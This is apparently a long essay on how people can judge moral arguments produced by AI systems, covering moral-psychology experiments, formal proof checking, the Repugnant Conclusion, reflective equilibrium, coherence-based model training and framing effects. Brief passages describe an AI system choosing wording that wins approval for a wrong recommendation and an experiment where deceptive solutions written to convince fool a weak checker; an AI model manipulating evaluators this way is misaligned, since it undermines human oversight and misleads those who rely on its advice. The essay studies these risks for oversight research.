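Later attempts to repeat the result failed. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, ran the experiment with 347 students at a Czech university, who rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings were 0.15 points higher after the strong argument than after the weak one when students answered at once, and 0.14 points higher when they waited. Neither the argument nor the wait had a statistically significant effect. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports this attempt and a second one with 717 students. In the second, ratings were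 slightly higher after the strong argument, but waiting still did not change the difference between the two arguments.

The Czech students condemned the siblings more harshly than the original participants had. In the first attempt, about two-thirds of them chose one of the two lowest ratings, so a weak argument could hardly have led to lower ratings than a strong one. The students also rated the siblings, not the arguments. A student could have noticed that one argument was much better and still thought incest was wrong for some other reason. So these experiments show how hard it is to change a verdict, but not whether people can tell good moral arguments from bad ones.

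In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked participants to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. Most participants kept their original choice whichever reasons they read, though those who read only opposing reasons were a little more likely to switch than those who read only supporting ones. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than the opposing ones.

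In 2020 Stanley and other colleagues found the same pattern among 3,001 people considering five less contentious social and political issues. Participants still preferred the reasons on their own side after the researchers controlled for how much participants said they already knew and how new the reasons were to them. Many of those who kept their position became more confident in it after reading a lot of reasons for both sides.

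Stanley and colleagues see this as biased evaluation, and some of it probably is, but some of it may be reasonable. A person who thinks promises matter a great deal will choose the option that keeps a promise, and will also think that keeping a promise is a strong reason. Either way, if an evaluator's opinion of an argument mostly follows from her verdict on its conclusion, she counts the same evidence twice when she treats that opinion as separate evidence.

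People let their view of the conclusion affect how they judge an argument even in logic, where the conclusion shouldn't matter. Consider the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." It sounds fine, but the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers, since dogs need water too. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, in which people who agreed with a conclusion were more likely to call the argument valid and worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. They were more careful when they disagreed. A panel member who already wants to favour younger patients is therefore the most likely to accept a bad argument for the kidney rule.

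Abstract moral premises may be especially hard to judge, because people can have weak feelings about them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used sleight of hand to reverse statements on a moral survey that participants had just completed. Someone who had agreed that it is wrong to do anything that might harm the innocent now seemed to have agreed that it is permissible. More than half the participants missed at least one reversal, and people gave coherent, detailed arguments for the view they had rejected minutes earlier. The researchers point out that if people had strong gut feelings about these statements, the reversed versions should have felt wrong. The evaluator's feelings about the abstract premise on page seven may be just as weak.

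People don't always change their moral views because of reasons. In the experiments in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people judged the same dilemmas on several occasions and often changed their ratings. Only a small share of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about the dilemma or discussed it with someone.

Longer exposure to arguments may have a larger effect. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that teaching people philosophy can change their views on controversial moral questions. They attribute the change to people relying less on intuition. If they are right, training evaluators this way may improve how they handle arguments but make their intuition a weaker check on those arguments.

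### What a proof can settle

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. Validity is the part of a moral argument that a computer can check. Here is a short valid argument for giving a kidney to the 30-year-old who joined the list last month:

1. When two patients need the same kidney, the authority should offer it to the one who would gain more years of life from it.
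2. The 30-year-old would gain more years of life from this kidney than the 67-year-old.
3. Therefore, the authority should offer this kidney to the 30-year-old.

The proof checker Lean could confirm almost instantly that the conclusion follows, and doctors could test the second premise against survival records. But the panel disagrees about the first premise, which Lean would treat as an assumption. If someone replaced "would gain more years of life from it" with "has waited longer", and changed the second premise to say that the 67-year-old has waited longer, Lean would confirm that the new premises imply that the authority should offer him the kidney. To choose between the two arguments, the evaluator has to use her intuitions again to decide which first premise seems right.

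She also has to check the translation into Lean, as she would for a mathematical conjecture. If "benefit" means years of life on page two and whatever the patient would choose on page six, the argument may depend on confusing the two. A formal version that uses one symbol for both meanings could pass Lean's check and hide the mistake.

Formal checking would still save her a lot of work. A 40-step argument might depend on only five premises. If Lean has checked every inference, she can spend her hour on the premises and the translation.

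Moral philosophers already have proofs worth checking. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a form of utilitarianism follows from assumptions that many people find reasonable. Suppose that each person ranks risky options according to the standard axioms of rational choice, so that a number *uᵢ* can represent how good an option is for person *i*. Suppose that an impartial planner's rankings obey the same axioms. Finally, suppose that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, and prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Harsanyi showed that the planner must then rank options by a weighted sum:

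*W* = *w₁u₁* + *w₂u₂* + … + *wₙuₙ*

Each weight *w* is a positive number that represents how much one person's good counts. Anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the weighted sum, even if she dislikes utilitarianism.

But a case can cast doubt on the assumptions. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney, and the planner thinks it would be equally good for either to have it. The axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to the first patient. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss seems better, because it gives both patients a fair chance. Someone who trusts that judgment more than the axioms will probably deny that the planner's rankings must satisfy them, but Harsanyi's proof would still be valid.

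Other proofs show that a set of attractive principles can't all be true. In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every theory about which populations are better than others has at least one implication that most people find very hard to accept. This is progress because it stops philosophers from searching for a theory that avoids all such implications, though it doesn't tell them which one to accept. AI systems are now very good at proving theorems, so they may produce many more results of this kind, and people could be sure of the logic without being able to follow it.

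*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a working prototype by Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros that puts some of this into practice. It uses AI to research a philosophical question, develop arguments and objections, and put together an answer. Each argument in its records lists its premises and, separately, a claim about how they support the conclusion, so users can challenge that claim without disputing the premises. If an argument has a formal version, Pensatura uses Lean to check that version.

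This layout should help an evaluator find the premises that matter. She will need the help because Pensatura already processes about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, far more than any panel could read. It currently handles philosophical questions about AI research, but Clay hopes to extend it to fields such as medicine and policymaking.

Clay also asks philosophers to help work out a standard for when such a system's philosophy would count as a success, which Lean can't supply. Justin Weinberg, who published the post on his philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls the project an interesting experiment but doubts the idea behind it that the point of philosophy is to deliver answers.

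### How far trained raters agree

Most moral arguments are meant to make a conclusion more plausible rather than prove it, and someone has to judge how strong their reasons are. If judging this is a skill, people who have it should often agree about which of two arguments is better.

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, had three experts rate arguments on 15 aspects of quality. These included logic, such as whether the premises gave the conclusion enough support; rhetoric, such as clarity and emotional appeal; and whether the argument dealt adequately with the other side. The experts also gave each argument an overall score.

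*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports rank agreement between pairs of experts ranging from about 0.43 to 0.55. On this scale, 1 means two experts ranked the arguments identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.43 means two experts agree on which argument is better in about 71% of pairs, and 0.55 means about 77%, compared with 50% by chance.

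That is enough agreement to show that the experts were responding to something in the arguments, but too little for anyone to rely on a single expert's ranking of two arguments. Averaging many raters' scores would cancel out their individual quirks but keep any preference they share, such as a liking for clear and confident prose. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small language model to write moral arguments that did well on these aspects of quality, but its moral judgment didn't improve.

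## What should an evaluator do when a plausible argument reaches a conclusion that seems wrong?

The evaluator on the ethics panel can check an argument's steps or its conclusion, and the two checks can give different results. Suppose an AI system gives her the following argument about which populations are better than others. The argument uses a scale of how good each life is for the person living it, where a wonderful life scores 100 and any life above 0 is worth living.

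1. **Start.** In world A, 1,000 people live at 100.
2. **Add.** Add 1,000 people who live at 20, without affecting anyone else. The newcomers have lives worth living and nobody loses anything, so the world is at least as good as before.
3. **Level.** Move all 2,000 people to 61. The average rises from 60 to 61 and the inequality disappears, so the world gets better.
4. **Repeat.** Add another 2,000 people at a fifth of the current level, level again, and keep going.

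Each round doubles the population and leaves people with 61% of the welfare they had. After two rounds there are 4,000 people with welfare of about 37. After ten there are 1,024,000 people with welfare of about 0.7, whose lives are barely worth living. If every round was an improvement, this huge population is better than 1,000 people with wonderful lives.

Derek Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion. His original statement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes, starts from at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life. Parfit's *Overpopulation and the quality of life* (2004) reaches the conclusion through the same two moves, adding people and then levelling.

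An evaluator who checks the steps will probably accept this argument, because adding happy people seems harmless and levelling seems good, but one who checks only the conclusion will probably reject it. Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't avoid the problem. According to the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), it arises for anyone who thinks we have some obligation to make the world better when no rights or promises are at stake.

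### Why logic leaves the choice open

Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out the problem as four claims that can't all be true. In plain words they are:

- **Addition:** adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make the world worse.
- **Levelling:** if two populations are the same size, the one with higher average welfare and more equality is better.
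- **Transitivity:** if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- **Denial:** a large population with wonderful lives is better than a much larger one with lives barely worth living.

The AI system's argument uses addition, levelling and transitivity to refute denial, but someone could instead use denial, levelling and transitivity to refute addition. Lean would confirm that both arguments are valid, as it would for the rival arguments about the kidney. Philosophers call keeping the premises and accepting the unwelcome conclusion "biting the bullet".

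Probabilities don't settle the matter either. Since at least one of the four claims is false, the evaluator's doubts about them must add up to at least 100%. If she is 90% sure of each, her doubts add up to only 40%, so she is too confident in at least one of them. Her doubts must increase by at least 60 percentage points in total, but she can't determine from the arithmetic which claims she should doubt more.

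Arrhenius's proof implies that every way of avoiding the conclusion has some implausible consequence. She could rank populations by their average welfare, which would block the step that adds the newcomers, because they lower the average from 100 to 60. But suppose 1,000 people live in agony at −100. Adding another 1,000 people at −80 would raise the average to −90, so on this view, creating 1,000 more lives of torment would be an improvement. If she gives up transitivity instead, she may find that B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C, and then she can't pick a best option.

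The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on the Repugnant Conclusion lists eight ways of dealing with it. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that such conclusions are more common than philosophers had thought, even among theories that supposedly avoid them. If so, a theory's repugnant implication gives us less reason to prefer a rival.

Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) agreed in a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, that a theory of population doesn't need to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be adequate. Some of them think the conclusion is true, and others are unsure. So an evaluator can't reject the argument because all the experts reject its conclusion, since they don't.

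### Revising judgments and principles together

The standard answer in moral philosophy, known as the method of reflective equilibrium, is to revise whichever claims one can give up most easily, then check how the revision affects one's other beliefs. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit the idea to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who was asking what justifies rules of logic. He answered that we drop a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change.

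John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it. In an early version, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he started only from judgments that were certain, stable and made after a careful look at the facts, by someone with nothing to gain. The judge also had to reach them without consciously applying a principle. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases too, which would have ruled out the trolley cases and Parfit's populations.

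Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) filters judgments less strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a considered judgment is one a person makes when she is able to judge well, is in a position to do so, and wants to get the answer right. She shouldn't be frightened or upset, for example, or stand to profit from the result. Rawls also allowed people to discard judgments they made with hesitation.

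Discarding hesitant judgments can settle a question before reflection begins. Many people are sure that the huge population is worse than A but hesitate over whether adding people is harmless. If they discard the hesitant judgment, they lose a premise of the argument, and the conclusion no longer troubles them. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, objected that a lack of confidence makes a judgment likely to be rejected in the end, but is no reason to exclude it from the start. His objection seems right, especially for an evaluator whose task is to learn from reasoning better than her own.

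Once someone has her considered judgments, she looks for principles that explain them. In a narrow reflective equilibrium, she fits principles to her initial judgments and changes only a few of those judgments. In a wide one, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She may abandon judgments she once thought beyond question. Rawls and Norman Daniels, an American philosopher who developed the distinction, both favoured the wide version.

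Daniels added that the background theories need support of their own. Suppose the evaluator rejects addition because she believes that nobody can benefit from coming into existence. That belief strengthens her case if she reached it by thinking about what harm and benefit are, but not if she holds it only because it would block the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Two evaluators, two answers

Imagine two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, who both start out believing all four claims.

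Ruth is surest that the huge population is worse than A, so she looks for a way to give up addition. She tries average welfare but drops it when she sees that it can count creating tormented people as an improvement. Next she tries a threshold, so that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above 5. To compare two worlds, she adds up how far each life is above or below 5. The argument now works for three rounds, reaching 8,000 people at about 23, and stops in the fourth because the newcomers' welfare would be only about 4.5. Ruth decides she can accept 8,000 people at 23 as better than A.

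Then she tests the threshold on a new case. Adding 1,000 people at 4, whose lives are worth living, lowers the world's total by 1,000 points. Adding ten people in torment at −80 lowers it by only 850. Her principle therefore implies that adding the ten tormented people would be better. She finds this awful, but she is still more confident in her judgment about the huge population, so she keeps the threshold.

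Omar is surest about addition, because he can't see how a world gets worse when people who are glad to be alive join it. He asks why the huge population seemed so bad. Psychologists have found that people's concern barely grows as the number of people affected grows, so he suspects that he was comparing one wonderful life with one dull life and ignoring the numbers. He also notices that he was picturing misery, although every life in the huge population is worth living. He gives up denial and adopts the principle that a world with more total welfare is better.

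That principle also has an implication that Omar dislikes but accepts. A world with 1,000 people in torment at −80 each and 260,000 people at 0.7 each has a total of 102,000, while world A has 100,000, so he has to say that the world containing the tormented people is better.

Ruth and Omar have both resolved the contradiction, changed their minds in response to cases, and relied on more than their first reactions. Neither has made a logical mistake. If a developer asks them to grade the AI system's argument, Omar will pass it and Ruth will fail it. Averaging their grades would give the argument half marks, which neither thinks it deserves.

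They also spent far more than an hour on it, and in its pure form the method has no natural end. The Stanford entry calls wide reflective equilibrium "an impossibly demanding method", because there are always more relevant principles and arguments to consider. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish, and he compared his own theory with only a few rivals.

### Putting numbers on an equilibrium

An AI system could do much of this work for the evaluator by searching through possible revisions of her views and proposing an equilibrium for her to check. The difficulty of that check would depend on exactly what she has to check.

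Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model of the method. It contains a fixed list of statements, the judgments a person accepts from that list, and a theory, which is a set of principles that also come from the list. The model gives each combination of judgments and theory a score:

*score* = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

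The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1, and each quality has its own formula:

- **Account** is how well the theory matches her current judgments. It equals 1 − (mismatches ÷ statements)². A judgment counts as a mismatch if the theory contradicts it or fails to imply it. If the theory implies something she has no opinion about, that counts as 0.3 of a mismatch.
- **Systematicity** is how much the theory settles with few principles. It equals 1 − ((principles − 1) ÷ statements the theory settles)².
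- **Faithfulness** is how far she has kept the judgments she started with. It equals 1 − (starting judgments denied or dropped ÷ statements)².

We can score a small example by hand, with one principle and three verdicts about kidneys:

- **The years rule:** each kidney goes to the matching patient who would gain the most years of life.
- **The actor:** a nurse who would gain 15 years comes before a famous actor who would gain two.
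- **The equal wait:** if two patients have waited equally long, one who would gain 20 years comes before one who would gain a single year.
- **The former donor:** the woman who once gave a kidney to a stranger comes before the younger man, who would gain more years.

The evaluator starts with the three verdicts and no opinion about the rule. The rule implies her verdicts on the actor and the equal wait but contradicts her verdict on the former donor. Among other options, she could accept the rule and change her mind about the donor, accept the rule and keep her verdict on the donor despite the contradiction, or reject the rule and use the three verdicts as her theory.

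| Option | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the rule, reverse the donor verdict | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.994 | 0.972 |
| Accept the rule, keep the donor verdict | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| Reject the rule, keep all three verdicts | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.863 | 0.988 |

For example, reversing the donor verdict gives up one starting judgment out of four statements, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.94.

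With the weights Beisbart and colleagues used in their own examples (0.35, 0.55 and 0.10), the evaluator should accept the rule and give the man the kidney. If she cares much more about faithfulness and much less about systematicity, she should reject the rule and give the woman the kidney. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers haven't said what the weights should be. So an AI system could correctly calculate and report a high score for either recommendation, depending on the weights.

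In the model, a person reaches equilibrium by finding the best theory for her current judgments, then the best judgments for that theory, and repeating these steps until nothing changes. She always stops eventually because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations. In 500 simulations with random starting judgments about seven statements, she stopped at the highest possible score 95% of the time. When the researchers varied the weights at random instead, she did so 88% of the time. One set of starting judgments had two equally good end points, and she reached one of them at random.

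These results are encouraging for a toy problem, but at each turn the person has to go through every possible theory or every possible set of judgments. Beisbart and colleagues concede that this is very demanding and suggest changing one judgment at a time instead.

### The cost of knowing that nothing better exists

The number of combinations grows very quickly. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, studied a simpler model in which a person either accepts or rejects each judgment. Some pairs of judgments fit together, and she satisfies the link between them if she accepts both or rejects both. Other pairs conflict, and she satisfies the link between them if she accepts one and rejects the other. Each link has a weight, and she aims to maximize the total weight of the links she satisfies.

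Each extra judgment doubles the number of ways to divide a set of judgments. Four judgments allow 16 divisions, and 20 allow 1,048,576. With 100 judgments there are more than 10³⁰, too many for any computer to try one by one.

Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent set of judgments is NP-hard. Their proof uses a puzzle called MAX CUT, in which the goal is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. If every line is a conflict between two judgments, the best split is also the most coherent division. A fast way to find the most coherent division would therefore solve MAX CUT quickly, along with thousands of other problems, such as large sudokus, for which nobody has a fast method. If P ≠ NP, as is conjectured, no such method exists.

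Ethics has only part of sudoku's generator–verifier gap, because an equilibrium is hard to find but only its score is easy to check. Twenty judgments have at most 190 links between them, so if an AI system proposes a division and reports its score, the evaluator can go through the links and confirm the score. But this doesn't show that no other division scores higher. A correct sudoku grid satisfies every rule, so she can recognize it without comparing it to other grids. The best set of moral judgments usually leaves some conflicts unresolved, and she can't tell by looking whether another set would leave fewer.

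In the easy case, a division satisfies every link, so no other division can be better. But when three principles each conflict with the other two, no division can satisfy more than two of the three links, and most people's moral views probably contain many such conflicts. A computer could still try every division of 20 judgments almost instantly, but an evaluator who spent one minute on each would need about two years of nonstop work.

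She might settle for an equilibrium that is nearly the best. Thagard and Verbeurgt adapted a method that guarantees, on average, at least 87.8% of the highest possible score, and simpler methods did just as well on the examples they tried. But a view that scores nearly as high as the best one can reach a different moral conclusion. In the kidney example, with the weights that Beisbart and colleagues used, the top two views score 0.994 and 0.978 but disagree about who gets the kidney.

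van Rooij and Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, also criticize the appeal to shortcuts. If people only ever use rules of thumb that sometimes miss the most coherent view, it is odd to explain their reasoning as finding the most coherent view.

Real moral problems can also be harder than this model allows. Thagard and Verbeurgt's model links only two judgments at a time, and they note that conflicts among three or more are much harder to compute. Parfit's problem is such a conflict, because any three of addition, levelling, transitivity and denial are compatible, but all four together are contradictory.

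The evaluator may not need the best possible view. If an AI system proposes a revision that resolves a conflict she cares about and creates no worse one, she can see that it improves on her current view, even if she would never have thought of it. This gap between producing and checking a revision is probably the most useful one that reflective equilibrium offers.

To use it, though, she has to know what she believes now. The system can't look up how sure she is that the former donor should come first, or whether she would give up that verdict before giving up the years rule. With 20 judgments, there are 190 pairs, and she would have to decide whether the two judgments in each pair fit together, conflict or are unconnected. At a minute a pair, this would take more than three hours, and she has only one hour. She would also be doing much of the deliberation she hoped to leave to the system.

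AI could identify some of the links between her beliefs for her. Huntsman and Thomas (2025) gave language models sets of statements and asked which ones supported or conflicted with each other. When there were few links, some of OpenAI's small reasoning models reconstructed the whole network correctly half the time, and current models are surely better at it. But those statements were written to have a definite pattern of links, so the models' answers could be checked against it. Someone's moral views have no such answer key. If a model labels her verdict on the donor as conflicting with her belief in equal treatment, only she can say whether it does.

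Another shortcut is to take the judgments one at a time and keep each one that fits those already accepted. Thagard and Verbeurgt suspect that people often reason roughly like this, because attention and memory are limited. The result then depends on which judgments someone considers first. If two principles conflict, she may keep the one she meets first even if the other fits more of her later judgments. An AI system that chooses which case to show her first could therefore influence which equilibrium she reaches.

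### Coherent and mistaken

An evaluator who takes all the time she needs and reaches a perfect equilibrium might still be wrong. If she rejected everything she had accepted and accepted everything she had rejected, she would get the same score on Thagard and Verbeurgt's measure, because she would satisfy exactly the same links.

Thagard and Verbeurgt respond that some judgments should get priority. In science these are observations, which the world helps to cause, so a theory that fits them has some contact with the world. They admit the problem is worse in ethics, where it isn't obvious which judgments could take the place of observations.

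Considered judgments are the natural candidates for checking such an argument, but the American philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs people hold most confidently are the most credible. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the example of someone who sincerely judges that morality requires killing people at random. If he is calm, well informed and confident, and has nothing to gain, his belief counts as a considered judgment on Rawls's account, so the method of reflective equilibrium admits it.

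Defenders reply that the method's value lies in the reflection that follows. A view that survives a wide range of arguments and theories is better supported than one nobody has tested. Someone who starts out committed to random killing and never gives it up resembles a scientist so committed to creationism that no evidence moves him, and we don't usually blame scientific method for that scientist's conclusions.

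The comparison helps less than it seems to. Other scientists can show the creationist fossils and rocks and explain why those are evidence whatever he thinks of them. Against the believer in random killing, we have mainly our own considered judgments. We are surely right to trust them over his, but both sides could follow the method, and it doesn't settle who is right. We can still use it to show that someone who believes Parfit's four claims has made a mistake somewhere.

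The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thinks we should discard many of our moral intuitions. He argues that we recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge because our ancestors evolved to react strongly to violence at close quarters. We have no such reaction to turning a trolley onto another track, because that has been possible for only a century or two. He thinks this difference has no moral importance, and concludes that moral theories shouldn't have to fit reactions of this kind.

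Supporters of wide reflective equilibrium say they can accept all this, because Singer's account of evolution is the kind of background theory they want people to consider. Singer thinks this makes the method almost empty, since it can absorb any criticism. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon accepts most of this criticism, but says the method still rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgments is beyond question or that another counts for nothing.

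Scanlon is right that this is a substantial rule, and it seems fair. But it does little to help the evaluator decide whether her horror at the huge population is evidence against the conclusion of the AI system's argument or comes from a failure to grasp large numbers. Ruth and Omar answered that question differently, and both answers are consistent with the method.

Disagreement like theirs may also be hard to resolve. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated communities in which every member was certain to reach an equilibrium. Even with many restrictions on how members deliberated, a community rarely settled on a small number of shared equilibria.

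Scanlon advises people in this position to trace where they diverged and ask who made the better choice there. If Ruth and Omar did this, they would find that they disagree about how far to trust feelings about large numbers. That question is much narrower than which populations are best, and psychologists could help answer it. If Ruth and Omar still disagreed, Scanlon would allow that both views might be equally justified. That may be right about two thoughtful people, but it doesn't tell a developer whose grades to use in training.

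Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" and said that it doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. That may satisfy someone who wants AI systems to reach conclusions that people would endorse on reflection. But if two people would endorse different conclusions after the same reflection, the developer still has to choose whose conclusions the system should reach.

### Training language models for coherence

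Several researchers have recently connected reflective equilibrium with the training of AI systems. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares reflective equilibrium with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Raw training text is like first intuitions, and human ratings are like considered judgments. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour much as philosophers test principles with counterexamples.

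Brophy also points out that the principles are used to correct the model's answers, but the model doesn't revise the principles when it reaches a convincing answer in a hard case. Developers can revise them, and Brophy accepts that the developers do the real reflecting. He suggests asking models to revisit their principles in light of new cases, or having models with different moral outlooks deliberate together. Those proposals would give people more candidate equilibria to check without making any of them easier to check.

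Newer training methods can make models much better at applying principles but no better at questioning them. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason about whether its answer follows whatever principles the user supplies. On principles that were not in its training, its answers won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons against those of models that were only given the principles as instructions. If the transplant authority supplied the years rule, such a model would probably apply it very well, and so would pass over the former donor unless somebody had written an exception for her.

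A more ambitious idea is to let a model improve by making its answers fit together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of answers as coherent if each is easy to predict from the others, and explicitly links this to reflective equilibrium. As in the earlier models, there are far too many combinations of answers to search, so the system picks one question, answers it again in light of its current answers to all the others, and repeats.

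In one experiment, a small language model worked on sets of 100 school mathematics problems without seeing the solutions. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. On new problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

In another experiment, closer to the evaluator's problem, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and wrong solutions designed to convince. When a far weaker model judged the solutions directly, it rated the deceptive ones higher. But the honest ones scored higher when the same weak model was used to measure how well solutions to related problems fitted together. So a weak checker can sometimes catch an error it couldn't have spotted in a single argument.

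This probably works in mathematics because correct solutions support one another, while a convincing mistake on one problem tends to conflict with the correct method on the next. But a bad moral principle can give consistent answers. For example, "Always give the kidney to the richer patient" gives an answer in nearly every case, and each answer is easy to predict from the others.

Qiu and colleagues' theory also implies that the method works well only if initial training gives the model a good approximation of the right answers. School mathematics plausibly meets this condition, since most published arithmetic is correct. In ethics, the training text records what people have thought, which may be wrong. A model trained only on the writings of a slave-owning society might well rate a defence of slavery as consistent with everything else in its training text.

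Too much coherence can also make a model worse. In preliminary runs, the model's answers narrowed to a set that fitted together well but scored badly. The researchers reduced the problem by drawing half the new answers from the model's original state, and they recommend stopping early. Even then, accuracy averaged 45.9% in the best round of each run and about ten points less at the end. They could identify the best round because they had the solutions to the mathematics problems.

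## How much do wording, framing and order change moral verdicts?

When an evaluator adjusts principles to fit her verdicts, an unstable verdict can lead her to the wrong principle. Her verdict might change when she reads the same facts in different words (a framing effect) or the same cases in a different order (an order effect).

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, reported the best-known framing effect. They asked students in the United States and Canada to imagine that the US is preparing for an unusual disease that experts expect to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read descriptions that counted lives saved, and another of 155 read descriptions that counted deaths.

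| Description | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" (22% chose this) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so both descriptions seem to offer the same sure option. The gambles also match. Yet support for the sure option was 50 percentage points lower when the description counted deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Skill with numbers doesn't seem to prevent it either. *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) reports framing effects in people who scored well on both numeracy and reflection.

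Later experiments have usually found a smaller effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, cites a 2014 project in which 36 teams repeated the experiment and found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original. Gaines also tested a version about Covid restrictions on 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This version mentioned the 600 people again when describing the lives saved, which may have helped readers see how many would die. Most other researchers who tried the problem that year found a substantial effect.

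### How many errors a gap implies

Even without knowing which programme is right, we can work out a minimum error rate from the gap. If 72 people in 100 would choose the sure option under one description and only 22 under the other, at least 50 would change their answer with the description. Each of those 50 is right under one description and wrong under the other. If people are equally likely to read either description, the 50 make 25 errors on average, so the average error rate is at least 25%. In general, if shares *p* and *q* of people choose the same option under the two descriptions, and *p* is larger:

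*average error rate* ≥ (*p* − *q*) ÷ 2

This counts only the errors that the change in wording guarantees. The total error rate in this experiment is much higher, because some people would choose the wrong programme under either description. If the sure option is right, 28% of people were wrong under the first description and 78% under the second, an average of 53%. If the gamble is right, the average is 47%.

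The minimum error rate can't exceed 50%, and it would reach 50% only if the wording changed everyone's answer. So framing effects alone can't show that moral intuitions are wrong more often than right, as Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* (2016).

The calculation assumes that the two groups were alike, which random assignment makes likely, and that both descriptions state the same facts. It also assumes that one programme is right and the other wrong. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so perhaps either choice is acceptable. Gaines calls risk aversion a taste, not an error. If that's correct, perhaps nobody in the experiment was wrong, but their choices are also weak evidence of which programme was better.

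An evaluator should worry most about the assumption that both descriptions are equally common, because someone else chooses the wording she reads. An AI system could get 72% of people like Tversky and Kahneman's students to approve the sure option by counting lives saved, or 78% to approve the gamble by counting deaths. Most of them would therefore accept its recommendation even when it was the wrong programme. The system wouldn't need to plan this if a developer trained it on people's approvals, because the training would favour whichever description got more of them.

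### Does "200 people will be saved" mean exactly 200?

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that people don't read the two descriptions as stating the same facts. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that number. Someone who says she has $20 for a taxi isn't lying if she has $25. Read this way, "200 people will be saved" allows that more might survive, and "400 people will die" allows that more might die. It would then make sense to prefer the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second.

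In one of Mandel's experiments, people chose between programmes for 600 people in a war zone, then said how they had understood the number in the sure option. Of the participants, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read the number as a minimum. When Mandel spelled out that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, only 24% read the number as a minimum and the framing effect disappeared.

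Because Mandel asked about the number after people had chosen, some may have picked whichever reading made their choice look sensible. Adding "exactly" tests his explanation more directly. In one of his earlier experiments, this narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the procedure with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Over two years, 63% of his 250 students chose to save exactly 200 people for sure, but only 25% chose to let exactly 400 die.

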